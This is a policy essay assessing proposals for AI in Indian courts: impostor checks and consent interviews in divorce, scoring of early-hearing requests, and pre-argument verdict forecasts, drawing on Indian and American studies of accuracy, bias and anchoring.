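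The real wife said she had never been to the court and that her husband had brought another woman in her place. She said that he kept living with her after the decree, and that she learned of the divorce in November from one of his colleagues. The Bar Council had no record of the lawyer who had supposedly acted for them both. The trial court withdrew the decree in 2009, and the husband appealed to the High Court. After that court's judgment, Singh (2012) reported in *Husband gets fake wife's yes to separate* that the wife, the lawyer and the notary had all been fake.

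In a more recent case, still unproven, a wife told the Madhya Pradesh High Court that an impostor had obtained a divorce in her name, using an Aadhaar card (the national identity card) different from her own. Seventeen months after the decree, Justice Shukla (2025), in *Smt. Himanshi Soni vs Raja Mahobiya*, sent her back to the family court to have the claim investigated. The divorce was contested, but the same trick would work in a joint petition.

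Software could check identity better than a judge. Matching a fingerprint or live photograph against the national identity record is much harder to fool than glancing at a photocopy. It won't stop every fraud, since the wife in the Madhya Pradesh case also accused court staff of taking part. It also confirms only who is speaking, so it wouldn't detect a husband standing behind the camera and pressuring his wife.

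Remote hearings make impersonation easier, because AI can copy a face and a voice during a live call. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video meeting with fake colleagues. A husband has plenty of recordings of his wife to copy, and often has her phone and papers too. The safest arrangement is for each spouse to join from a court or legal aid office, where an official checks their identity and makes sure they are alone. Something similar already happens in unusual cases, such as when a spouse joins from jail, where staff know who the prisoners are. *Pune Court Ends 12-Year Marriage*, by Bhatkhande, reports that a Pune family court took a jailed husband's consent by video.

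The Supreme Court has raised the problem of fake evidence in general terms. In *Neha Lal Versus Abhishek Kumar*, a January 2026 case, the couple had lived together for 65 days and then filed more than forty cases against each other. Justice Bindal (2026) wrote that evidence in such disputes is sometimes "even created, which is more often in the era of artificial intelligence".

The remark about people fabricating evidence with AI is a reasonable warning from experienced judges, but it is weak evidence of how common this is. The judges gave no figures and identified no AI-made item in the case before them. The husband also opposed the divorce, so consent documents weren't the issue. Reports made the remark sound stronger than it was. Mittal (2026), in *Evidence Fabricated Often Using AI In Matrimonial Cases; False Allegations Rampant*, described serious concern about AI-generated evidence.

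People can also dismiss real recordings as fake. In Bhopal, a wife said that AI had generated an entire video of her abusing her husband and mother-in-law, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Turns Shield To Counter Digital Photo, Video Evidence Of Infidelity*. A spouse who regretted a divorce could say the same about her recorded consent. A court that relied on recordings would need to store them securely from the start and have an official who could testify that the spouse was there.

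Moving divorces online would make it harder to pass off forged decrees. The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Couple Stunned After 4 Years To Learn Their ‘Divorce’ Was Fake* reports that a man posing as a lawyer sold a couple a forged decree, and they found out four years later that they were still married. With a public website for checking decrees, they could have discovered the forgery the day they received it.

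### The case for letting AI ask the questions

The best argument for using AI here is that judges often don't check consent very well. A rushed judge may ask the wife one vague question in open court, in a language she only half understands, with her husband a few feet away. An AI could speak to her alone, in her own language, for as long as she liked. It could read the settlement aloud, ask her to explain it back, and ask every spouse the same specific questions about violence and threats. It could repeat these checks before the decree.

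There is some evidence that people disclose more to a computer than to an interviewer. Hussain and colleagues (2015) combined studies of screening for partner violence and found that the odds of disclosure were 37% higher on a computer than in a face-to-face interview. But most of those studies took place in clinics in rich countries, and Rathod and colleagues (2011) found that the two methods gave inconsistent estimates of domestic violence in Bengaluru, so an Indian court shouldn't assume that the advantage carries over. The computers in these studies also asked fixed questions, and a conversation with a modern AI might work better or worse.

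An AI interview at home would miss the women whose consent most needs checking. In the 2019–21 health survey, about 28% of women aged 15 to 49 were not literate, only 54% had a mobile phone that they themselves used, and a third had ever used the internet. These figures have surely improved since, but women who still lack their own phone are likely to be among those most dependent on their husbands. Spoken questions would help women who can't read, but not if the husband owns the phone and can listen in. Speech software also tends to make more mistakes with dialects and smaller languages, so women should be able to ask for a person at any point.

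Justice Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court, speaking in Jabalpur the day after Justice Bagchi, proposed safeguards for resolving disputes online. He was not discussing AI divorce courts, but the safeguards fit this problem well. He warned that a badly designed system could become "a fast lane for an unfair outcome". Pratap reports in *Technology can undermine justice if poorly designed* that he asked for equal bargaining power, an impartial decision-maker (whether a person or an algorithm), strong cybersecurity, informed consent "rather than blind compliance", and continuous human oversight. He also wanted online systems to be hybrid, so that people without good access to technology could still take part.

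Equal bargaining power is the hardest of these to provide, because an interview can't give a wife an income or somewhere to live. A court can partly reduce the imbalance by offering her a free lawyer before she signs. Cybersecurity is more important here than in most court systems, since a leaked answer could get someone beaten. The court should keep the interview out of the file the husband can read, and arrange in advance how a counsellor will reach her safely. If she says something that affects the decision, the judge will also have to hear the husband's side, without revealing more of what she said than necessary.

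To support human oversight, the AI should pass on the spouse's own words and leave further questions to a counsellor. This would also fit the draft Regulations better than scoring how sincere she sounded, since the draft bans scoring credibility. The judge would still speak to both spouses before the decree, but would have a reason to spend two minutes with one couple and half an hour with another.

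## Moving early-hearing requests and procedural directions to AI

AI could sort early-hearing requests and handle most routine directions. This would be a better place to start than divorce, because a court can often correct a mistake in the queue within days. But Justice Bagchi's plan to take early hearings "completely" away from people goes too far. Any tool would rank litigants by rules that somebody chose, and a person who is refused an early hearing can lose a home or a defence. The Supreme Court has also already reduced judges' role in this work, mostly through fixed rules that don't require AI.

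### Who decides early hearings now

Lawyers in the Supreme Court used to ask for an early date by "mentioning" the case aloud to the Chief Justice. A November 2025 circular ended most of this, according to SCC Online's *oral mentioning of matters before CJI* (2025). A lawyer now gives a form and a letter of urgency to a Mentioning Officer, normally by 3 pm the day before. The officer checks the request and lists it for a registrar, a senior court official, who asks the Chief Justice for a decision.

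Some cases no longer need an early-hearing request. SCC Online's *Automatic listing of urgent cases* (2025) describes a rule under which the Court lists certain new cases within two working days, once staff have verified them and the lawyer has fixed any defects. The rule covers bail, death sentences, habeas corpus (challenges to unlawful detention), eviction, demolition and "any other matter involving urgent interim relief". A simple program could apply the rule to every category except the last.

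Judges spend more time on formal applications for early hearings in cases that the Supreme Court has already agreed to hear in full. In a December circular, the Supreme Court of India (2025) put these applications at the top of the list for "miscellaneous days", when judges hear mostly short matters. High Court practices vary, but the judges assigned to a type of case usually decide whether to hear a case early.

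When Justice Bagchi and Chief Justice Surya Kant sat together during the court vacation in December 2025, lawyers began mentioning cases as soon as the hearing opened, despite the new circular. The Deccan Herald reported that the Chief Justice sent them to the registry, which would examine their reasons.

The registry makes mistakes too. Roy's *Will find who is to blame for misplacing files* reports a lawyer's allegation that an urgent case went unlisted for more than ten days because of a registry lapse. The Chief Justice asked for a complaint so that he could find out who was responsible. If the allegation is right, ordinary tracking software could have flagged the delay on the third day.

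### Which directions can defeat a claim

Many procedural directions are clerical. Software can send a notice, check whether an affidavit has arrived, list missing documents and propose a date when both lawyers are free. If it makes a mistake, someone will probably notice and lose a few days at most.

Refusing more time is different, because a defendant who hasn't filed a written defence may lose without a trial. Suppose a summons reaches the defendant in a civil suit on 1 March. The Code of Civil Procedure gives him until 31 March to file his defence, and the court can extend that to 30 May. In an ordinary suit, the judge can accept the defence even later for a good reason. In a commercial suit, the judge can't accept it after 29 June.

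Software could safely enforce the June deadline if nobody disputes when the summons arrived, because the judge has no choice about it. But if a defendant makes a request in April and says he has been in hospital, somebody has to decide whether to believe him and whether the excuse is good enough.

Granting extra time can also do harm. A husband who keeps asking for another fortnight to disclose his income may leave his wife without maintenance for months, even if each request looks reasonable. A sensible rule would let software grant one short extension when the other side doesn't object, and send all other requests to a person.

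That person need not be a judge. Registrars in the Supreme Court can already decide some requests for time to file papers, and a party who disagrees can appeal to a judge. The Orissa High Court's *Powers of the Registrar, Deputy Registrar and other Officers of the Court* lists more clerical duties, such as receiving appeals and issuing notices on applications about wills. DAKSH's *Powers of Registrar* (2025), a chapter of rules from a civil society group working on court reform, treats the registrar's work as "quasi judicial". Under these rules, any dissatisfied party could require a judge to consider the matter by giving written reasons. An AI that issued directions would need at least the same safeguard.

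### Three applications and two sets of weights

The simplest early-hearing tool would score each application out of ten on each of Justice Bagchi's four criteria (time pending, best disposal time, age and whether the case involves women), multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

The three applications scored below are invented. Each gets one point for every year it has been pending, up to ten, and up to ten points for a short hearing, on the theory that the court should finish quick cases first. Applicants get one point for every four years over the age of 40, up to ten, and women get ten points.

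| | Land compensation | Dismissal from a job | Widow's pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Man, 56 | Woman, 48 | Woman, 82 |
| Time pending | 12 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Hearing needed | Two days | Half a day | Half an hour |
| Pendency score | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Disposal score | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Age score | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Women score | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total if pendency counts for 70% and the rest 10% each** | **7.6** | **5.9** | **4.3** |
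| **Total if pendency counts for 10% and the rest 30% each** | **2.8** | **5.7** | **8.9** |

The first set of weights puts the land case first and the widow's last, and the second set reverses the order. If the other three criteria always share the remaining weight equally, even raising the weight on pendency from 47% to 51% is enough to reverse it. A programmer could choose either figure without realising that the choice decides the order of the cases.

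The first set of weights treats long delay as the worst wrong, while the second favours vulnerable people and quick results. Nothing about the cases shows which weights are right. The Supreme Court has recently made both kinds of choice. *Teamwork among Supreme Court judges is excellent* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Court decided to set up four benches for its oldest cases after studying pendency and listing patterns. The Court's December 2025 circular created separate places in the list for disabled people and acid attack victims, people over 80, people below the poverty line and legal aid cases.

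Both times, the Chief Justice made or explained the choice in public, and lawyers could argue with it. Judges should choose a tool's weights the same way and publish them with examples of cases that would move up or down. Letting software do the arithmetic is then uncontroversial.

The criteria also need definitions. The "best" disposal time might favour cases that a judge can finish quickly, as in the example, or cases that have overrun a target, which would help the land owner. The criterion for cases "involving women" is meant to help women, but it could also cover a case in which a landlord is trying to evict a woman. Giving the landlord ten points because his tenant is female could then lead to her being evicted sooner.

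In a study of AI in Indian courts for the United Nations Development Programme, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026) similarly warned that a scheduling tool that prioritises cases by gender, age or profession may disadvantage everyone outside the favoured groups. That doesn't make such priorities wrong, and the Constitution expressly allows special provision for women. But the land owner in the example has waited twelve years, and under the second set of weights he could keep waiting as newer cases overtook him. A limit on how long any case can wait would address this.

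### How applicants and urgent cases would cause trouble

Lawyers would quickly learn what raises a score. They might add an elderly mother as a party to a family property claim, or describe an ordinary money dispute as a threat to someone's home. The Supreme Court already guards against some of this by requiring an official document proving that a litigant belongs to one of the four new groups. But no official document can prove that a case is urgent, so letters of urgency would be easier to abuse.

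If a language model read those letters, a lawyer could use another model to rewrite a letter until it scored well. Richer litigants would probably do this first, but cheap chatbots might soon let everyone do it, and then the court would learn very little from the letters. The tool should therefore ignore the lawyer's adjectives and take what it can from the court's own records, such as filing dates and earlier orders.

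Some urgent cases would score low even if the lawyer wrote the request honestly. For example, a 30-year-old woman who is 25 weeks pregnant might ask a High Court for permission to end the pregnancy because she is past the ordinary legal limit. She would score zero for pendency because her case is new, and zero for age because she is 30. Even if she scored nine for a short hearing and ten as a woman, her total would be 1.9 under the first set of weights and 5.7 under the second. The widow's pension case would rank above hers under both sets, even though a pension can be paid late and a decision about the pregnancy has to be made quickly.

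The formula fails here because none of the four named criteria measures what a delay would do to the applicant. Justice Bagchi allowed for other considerations, and urgency should be the first of them. A current language model would very likely classify the pregnancy case as urgent from a plain account of the facts. It would be useful for picking out such cases and sending them to a person at once, but it shouldn't have the power to reject them. Bail, detention and demolition cases should skip the scoring, as they already skip the ordinary request process in the Supreme Court.

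Even perfect scoring of early-hearing requests can't create more hearing time. Suppose a court hears 20 cases a day and moves one case from 500th place to 20th. That applicant is heard 24 sitting days sooner, while 480 other cases each move back one place, and their delays add up to the same 24 days. Nobody would notice a single move, but a litigant whom 200 cases overtake waits ten sitting days longer, and more if those cases need long hearings.

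The people who lose those days get no notice and no chance to object. Many will be litigants who didn't know they could ask for an early date, or whose lawyers didn't bother. Probably the best reason to build a tool is that it could help them more than the present system does, by scoring every pending case and not only those with an application.

### What review by a person would cost and catch

Suppose a High Court gets 100 early-hearing requests a day, sits 220 days a year and uses a tool that would refuse 70 of each day's requests. Suppose also that two in every 100 requests are so urgent that delay would do lasting harm, and that the tool wrongly refuses one in ten of those. On these assumed figures, the tool would refuse 44 urgent requests a year.

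An officer who spent six minutes on each refusal would need seven hours a day, about one full-time job. At 500 rupees an hour, the work would cost 7.7 lakh rupees a year. If the officer caught 70% of the serious mistakes, 31 of the 44 people would be helped, at roughly 25,000 rupees each. This is cheap when a mistake could leave someone homeless or in jail.

The 70% may be optimistic, because only one refusal in 350 would be a serious mistake, and England's early divorces showed how easily people miss rare errors in a long run of files. The officer should read the applicant's letter before seeing the score, so that the score doesn't influence how the officer reads it. The court could also include test requests to check whether the officer was still reading each one properly.

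A right to ask for a judge, as in the DAKSH rules, would catch some of the rest, because applicants know best how urgent their cases are. If one in ten refused applicants used it and each request took five minutes, judges across the High Court would spend a total of 35 minutes a day on these requests. If all of them used it, the total would be nearly six hours and much of the saving would disappear, so the court would have to monitor closely how many people use it.

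Checking refusals doesn't catch people who get an early date they don't deserve. To look for them, the officer could also check five of the day's 30 approvals, which would take another half an hour.

### What AI already does in Indian courts

Indian courts have little experience with AI that ranks cases. Gujarat's predictive docket software may be the main exception. A February 2026 document from the Press Information Bureau lists "intelligent scheduling" among the benefits of AI in the courts, but the tools it describes are for other tasks. An SCC Online article on trial courts includes intelligent scheduling in the plans for the current phase of eCourts, the national programme to computerise the courts. The programme has funding for new technology until 2027.

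The Supreme Court's defect-detection tool comes closest to procedural AI. The Court's registry built it with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to check electronic filings for missing documents, wrong formatting and other breaches of the filing rules. In February only a small group of lawyers was testing it. The government said the tool was meant to find defects early, not for "automation of acceptance", so registry staff still decide whether a filing is in order. The tool is a good model for procedural directions, since it gives lawyers a list of problems to fix and nobody loses a case because of it.

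Transcription and translation are much further along. The Supreme Court uses AI to transcribe arguments before its Constitution Benches, which hear major constitutional cases, and has been extending this to ordinary hearings. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that by December 2025, courts in nine states were using Adalat AI, the tool that Kerala made compulsory for witness statements. Other AI tools translate Supreme Court judgments into 18 Indian languages, and High Courts hire retired judges and lawyers to check the translations.

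Human checks on AI transcription vary between courts. In one pilot court in Delhi, staff tell everyone that software is transcribing the evidence. A stenographer then checks the text, and the witness and the judge sign it. Karnataka uses a commercial transcription service without the manual verification that the Supreme Court gets from the same company. If the software changed a witness's "did not" to "did", the Delhi court would be much more likely to catch the error.

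Research tools have been used less than their publicity suggests. The government document says LegRAA supports judges by analysing documents and finding relevant law, but the SCC Online article reports that judges had not yet adopted it in their routine work. The sources disagree about SUPACE. The government called it experimental and not yet in regular use, while the article reports that the Delhi and Bombay High Courts use it for criminal cases. Both may be describing a limited trial. Either way, most judges did not use SUPACE, which Justice Bagchi defended in January.

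Public spending on AI is small for a court system of this size. The current phase of eCourts has a budget of 7,210 crore rupees (about 72 billion) for roughly 8,300 court establishments. According to DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, 53.57 crore of that, less than 1%, is set aside for AI, blockchain and other future technology.

Their study is the best account of how courts use AI in practice. The researchers interviewed judges, registry staff, technology companies and others, and visited courts using the tools. They found trials with no end date or agreed measure of success, which they called "perpetual pilots". Vendors often got into courts through personal contacts, and projects could stall when the judge who championed them was transferred. One judicial officer bought an AI tool with money from the computer equipment budget.

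They also found staff using free chatbots that no court had approved. This is risky. In 2025, a Bengaluru judge cited two Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and the lawyer who challenged the ruling suggested that AI was the cause. On 1 December 2026, *MP High Court Order Indicates Use Of AI Prompt* (Pahwa, 2026) reported that the Madhya Pradesh High Court had put an order about court fees on its website with signs that a judge had used AI to draft it. A ban on AI decisions may have little effect if judges already use chatbots privately and nobody keeps a record.

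The study relies on interviews and doesn't measure how often the tools make mistakes or how much time they save. It is strong evidence that courts adopt AI haphazardly, but it can't show whether a well-run early-hearing tool would work. It also found that many courts still keep paper files and registers alongside their computer records, and that the digital data has serious gaps. If a clerk entered the wrong filing date, an early-hearing tool would miscalculate how long the case had been pending and could leave it at the back of the queue for years.

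### Chief Justice Kogje's alternative

Chief Justice Kogje's proposals at the Jabalpur conclave would avoid most of these problems, because his tools for registering cases, checking papers and finding the right court would help people prepare a case without ranking or refusing it. According to Pratap and Nath, his one condition for AI that guides the public was that it must make clear that general information isn't professional legal advice.

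His proposed legal aid link would find accused people who qualify for a free lawyer, connect them with one and monitor whether the lawyer was representing them effectively. This might do more for urgent liberty cases than a better score would, because a prisoner without a lawyer is unlikely to file an early-hearing application.

He also worried that technology might leave some people out, as the title of Pahwa (2026), *AI Must Not Create New Barriers For Common Man To Access Justice*, indicates. One of his examples of delay was a small business owner who gives up a good claim because enforcing it would cost more than it is worth. None of Justice Bagchi's four criteria would reliably help that person.

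Kogje's suggestion that AI group similar cases is the most promising for reducing the backlog. If 300 land owners have appeals that depend on the same question about compensation, a court that hears one of them early may be able to settle the others quickly. Moving a case up the list normally delays the cases behind it, but here it could reduce the overall wait. A judge would still have to confirm that the cases were alike, and each owner would need a chance to explain why their case was different.

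## Giving judges a predicted verdict before argument

Justice Bagchi's plan would show judges an AI forecast before argument, which is a bad time to do it. Seeing a number early can pull judges' decisions towards it, and no published Indian study shows that AI can predict a case accurately from the papers a court has at that stage. Today's best models do apply clear legal rules more consistently than many judges, and a good forecast could help people settle. It would do more good in settlement talks, or after the judge has reached a provisional view.

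### Why he chose these cases

Justice Bagchi presumably chose the three kinds of case Roy listed (cheque dishonour, land acquisition and commercial claims for money) because judges decide so many of them on documents and settled rules.

In a cheque case, the law presumes that the person who signed the cheque owed the money unless they show otherwise. The recipient must demand payment in writing within 30 days of learning that the bank refused the cheque, give the signer 15 days to pay, and file a complaint within a month after that. Anyone who has the cheque, the bank's memo and the postal receipts can often guess the verdict.

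Land acquisition cases are usually about the amount of compensation. Under the 2013 land acquisition statute, officials start from a market value based largely on sales of similar land nearby, multiply it by a set factor in rural areas, and then double the result. In a commercial claim for money, the lender or supplier often has a signed contract and unpaid invoices, and the other side may have no real defence.

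But some of these cases are hard. The signer of a cheque may say he handed it over blank as security and the lender filled in too large a sum. Land owners and officials may disagree about which nearby sales are comparable, and a buyer may say the goods were defective. The result then depends on which witness or expert the judge believes. Cheque dishonour is also punishable by up to two years in prison, so the judge might see a predicted conviction before the defence lawyer has argued.

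### How software makes a forecast

The older method is to train a model on past judgments. Developers collect thousands of them, label each by who won, remove the passage announcing the result, and let the model learn which wording tends to go with which outcome. They then test it on judgments it has not seen. For a new case, the model might give an 82% chance of conviction. The newer method is to give a general language model the case file and the relevant law, and ask which side should win.

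A model trained on past judgments predicts what courts usually do, which may differ from what the law requires. Suppose judges in one district regularly award land owners 20% less than they should. The model would learn to predict the underpayment and, when tested against past judgments, would score better than a model that worked out the correct amount. If judges then relied on its predictions, their new judgments would become training data for the next version, and the underpayment could continue for years.

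Predicting what judges usually do can sometimes work better than leaving each judge to decide. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an American study of bail. A model trained to copy judges' release decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it followed their usual approach without their lapses. This is a good argument for forecasts where judges' usual approach is sound.

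Most tests of prediction are easier than the task would be in court, because the model reads facts that a judge wrote up after deciding whom to believe. A judgment might state, for example, that the accused gave no believable explanation of how the complainant got his cheque. Before argument, the file would contain only the complainant's evidence that the cheque repaid a loan and the accused's evidence that someone stole it.

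### What Indian studies have found

The early landmark was the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) of 2021, which contains about 35,000 Supreme Court cases, according to *IMLJD* (2026), a paper on a newer collection of matrimonial cases. In the original tests, the best model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, while legal experts got 94%. Both read judgments with the final decision removed but much of the court's reasoning left in.

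Researchers now have far more data, including a 2025 collection of over 700,000 cases, but the same problem affects some of the best recent scores. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) tested a system on 3,044 appeals and reported an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of 81.5 out of 100. The system picks out the appeal court's findings and final ruling, then compares that ruling with what the appellant wanted. This could help sort old judgments, but before argument there is no ruling for the system to read.

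Models score much lower when they see only the facts. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) used about 16,000 judgments in which law students had marked the factual passages. The best model correctly predicted 61% of outcomes from those passages. Always predicting rejection would have scored about 52%, because courts had rejected that share of the appeals in the test. When software picked out the passages instead, the best score was 81%, and always predicting success would have scored 61%. That result is less reliable because the software sometimes labelled passages wrongly and may have included some of the court's reasoning.

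In *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025), a model given the facts of Supreme Court cases predicted the rulings with only 51% to 54% accuracy, and adding relevant statutes and earlier cases did not help. Accuracy reached 67% when the model was given the statutes and a summary of the whole judgment, but the researchers had asked for summaries that included the ruling. Legal professionals gave the model's explanations average scores between 3.9 and 5.5 out of 10, depending on what the model had been given.

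A model that is wrong a third of the time when its input probably contains the answer is a weak model. Nigam and colleagues used a small version of Llama 3.1, and Nair and Anish got their best results from GPT-4o mini. Both models date from 2024. Current models would very likely do better, but nobody seems to have published a test of one on original Indian trial files. The existing studies also use English-language judgments from the higher courts, whereas a cheque case starts before a magistrate, often with papers in another language.

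The reasons a model gives may be less reliable than its prediction. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025), advanced law students compared AI work with a junior lawyer's. The AI often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and spotting issues, but it frequently invented material in specialised legal research. Newer models probably do this less, but a judge would still need to check every case cited in a forecast.

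Few studies have tested Indian legal prediction for bias. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained a simple model to predict bail from Hindi documents. They found that how often the model predicted a given result differed by roughly 24 percentage points (0.237) between features associated with Hindus and those associated with Muslims. *FairI Tales* (2025), a general test of language models outside the courts, found consistent bias against Dalits and other marginalised castes. *InSaAF* (2024), which also considers gender and region, warns that legal data contains few cases involving tribal and remote caste groups, so models may work best for the majority.

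Before using a current model, a court should find out how it would treat a Dalit land owner, because these results don't show that. Testers could give the model the same file twice, changing only the surname, which often reveals caste or religion in India. Removing names from every file would help, but a village or occupation can reveal the same thing.

### AI compared with American judges

The best evidence that AI can apply the law comes from two experiments in the United States. In the first, GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Posner and Saran (2026) describe the experiment in *Judge AI*, which they first posted online in January 2025.

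The appeal had four versions. An earlier decision supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or one who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. It mostly followed the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges were influenced more by his character than by the earlier decision. When the earlier decision supported upholding the remorseful man's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time and the judges upheld it 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

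The judges were free to depart from the earlier decision, so this doesn't prove they were wrong. A war crimes appeal is also very different from a bounced cheque case.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The injured woman's pain and suffering came to $750,000, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not. In half the versions, the judge had to follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a looser standard favored the law of the state where both people lived.

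GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the answer the designers considered correct in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro did the same. The judges gave that answer 52% of the time.

Scores varied widely among older models, with GPT-4o at 90% and GPT-4.1 at 50%. GPT-4.1 got every case right under the looser standard and every case wrong under the clear rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the people lived. Repeating a question wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because GPT-4.1 would have given the same wrong answer each time.

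The 52% figure probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard has only one correct answer, so some judges may have used discretion that the law gave them. Judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the clear rule and 45% under the standard, on average across the four versions under each state's law. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Many seem to have disliked the cap, which judges applied in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran leave open whether a judge who bends a rule to compensate an injured person fully is worse than an AI that never bends one.

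Despite these doubts, the follow-up is strong evidence that the best models can apply clear law to settled facts. But in both experiments, the facts were settled before the AI began. The war crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, and a fictional judge had already made the findings about the car accident. In a cheque case where the signer says he gave a blank cheque as security, the court has to settle the facts itself.

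Skilful lawyers could also influence the forecast. Legal Futures, a British legal news site, reported on 2026 research in which the quality of the advocate had a striking effect on AI judges' decisions. Dr Suttle, one of the researchers, said that such a judge favours whoever can afford the best advocates. Human judges have this weakness too, but a forecast based on written filings would let the richer side benefit from better drafting before the poorer side's lawyer had spoken.

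### How numbers and recommendations affect judges

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in judges. In one of the best known, from 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a hopeless request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. The request contained no useful information about the man's injuries, but it apparently reduced the average award by 29%.

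In a German experiment from 2006, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave about eight months and those who rolled a low one about five.

Unlike a dice roll, a good forecast contains real information, so a judge should give it some weight. But judges may give too much weight to a forecast that is wrong. The risk is probably greatest in land cases, where the forecast would be a sum of money and the judge has to choose a sum. If the forecast were 30 lakh rupees and the right figure were 45 lakh, the judge might award 38 lakh and think the owner had done well.

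Research on judges who use AI recommendations in real cases is more reassuring. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised field trial with 1,891 cases, in which some judges' bail files included a computer's assessment of the risk of releasing the accused. Judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, though they would often have made the same decision anyway. The assessment did not significantly change how often they were wrong about who would reoffend. Other American studies found that judges often overrode such tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance so far.

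These results should ease the worry that judges will simply obey software, but they don't settle the question for predicted verdicts. A predicted verdict gives the judge the whole answer, whereas a risk score covers only one part of a bail decision. The tool also didn't make bail judges in the trial more accurate, which gives little reason to adopt one. And a judge who saw a forecast in every file might come to rely on it more. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes this possibility in a mathematical model, but as an assumption, not a finding about real judges.

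Indian magistrates are usually short of time, so research on pathologists working under time pressure offers a comparison. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice improved pathologists' work overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them into mistakes they probably would not have made alone. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it did bring the pathologists' answers closer to the AI's wrong advice.

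### A 90% accurate forecast in 1,000 cases

If a forecast is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, it is wrong in 100. If judges correct half of those mistakes and never reject a correct forecast, 50 wrong results remain. The table shows what happens when judges do reject some correct forecasts, and compares the results with those of judges working alone. All the rates are assumptions, since nobody knows how often Indian judges decide such cases wrongly.

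| How the cases are decided | Wrong results in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Judges follow every forecast | 100 |
| Judges correct half the wrong forecasts and accept every right one | 50 |
| Judges correct half the wrong forecasts and reject 2% of the right ones | 68 |
| Judges correct half the wrong forecasts and reject 5% of the right ones | 95 |
| Judges alone, wrong in 5% of cases | 50 |
| Judges alone, wrong in 10% of cases | 100 |
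| Judges alone, wrong in 15% of cases | 150 |

The forecast would help judges who are wrong 15% of the time, but it would do nothing or make things worse for judges who are wrong only 5% of the time. The effect depends heavily on the forecast's accuracy. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 cases would produce ten wrong forecasts and perhaps five wrong results, an error rate few judges could match. At 61%, the best score from facts that law students had marked, there would be 390 wrong forecasts, and 195 wrong results even if judges corrected half of them.

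The totals don't show that the forecasts change who loses. If judges are wrong in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they would correctly decide 90 of the 100 wrongly forecast cases on their own. If they get only 50 right after seeing the forecasts, 40 people lose cases they should have won. The forecasts also prevent the judges' own mistakes in 90 other cases, so the total number of errors still falls from 100 to 50. Many people would accept that trade, but the 40 would have a strong complaint, because a judge working alone would have decided for them.

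A program that is 90% accurate can also be useless to a judge. If courts convicted in 90% of cheque cases, a program could reach that accuracy by always predicting conviction. A court should therefore check how much more accurate the forecast is than always predicting the most common result, and how accurate it is when the accused has a real defence.

### Settlement, consistency and a fair hearing

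Forecasts could help most with settlement, because parties often go to trial when both are too confident of winning. Suppose a supplier sues a buyer for 10 lakh rupees and a trial would cost each side 1 lakh. The supplier thinks he has a 95% chance of winning, so he won't accept less than 8.5 lakh. The buyer puts the supplier's chances at 40% and won't pay more than 5 lakh. If both believed a forecast of 80%, they would both expect to do better by settling for between 7 and 9 lakh than by going to trial.

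A mediator could show the parties the forecast before the case reaches court, so the judge wouldn't need to see it. Indian law already requires most commercial claimants to try mediation before they sue, unless the case is urgent. The forecast would have to come with a warning about its error rate. Otherwise, a small supplier who needs cash might accept a low offer because the forecast wrongly put his chances of winning at 30%.

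The other good argument for forecasts is that judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed widely even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. They also report an estimate that at least 20% of bail judges in one American dataset made systematic mistakes about risk. In India, a forecast could show that two neighbours with similar land had received very different compensation. A High Court could look for such gaps after judgment, without influencing the judge in advance. But judges might start following the forecast to avoid being flagged, so the court should use the results to train judges and not to decide promotions. France went further in 2019 and banned using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions.

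The main objection to showing judges the forecast before argument is that it would be unfair. A party is entitled to a judge who hasn't already decided, and starting from the forecast gives one side an advantage. The other side's lawyer might have to answer the forecast without knowing what the software had relied on. In a cheque case, the accused already has one presumption to overcome, and the forecast would in practice add a second. The draft Regulations would ban such forecasts.

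Public opinion may not protect litigants from careless checking, because a court could keep the public's trust while its judges barely looked at the files. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw a decision by an algorithm as less fair than one by a person. Even a minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation removed this difference, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank.

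### Showing the forecast after the judge has decided

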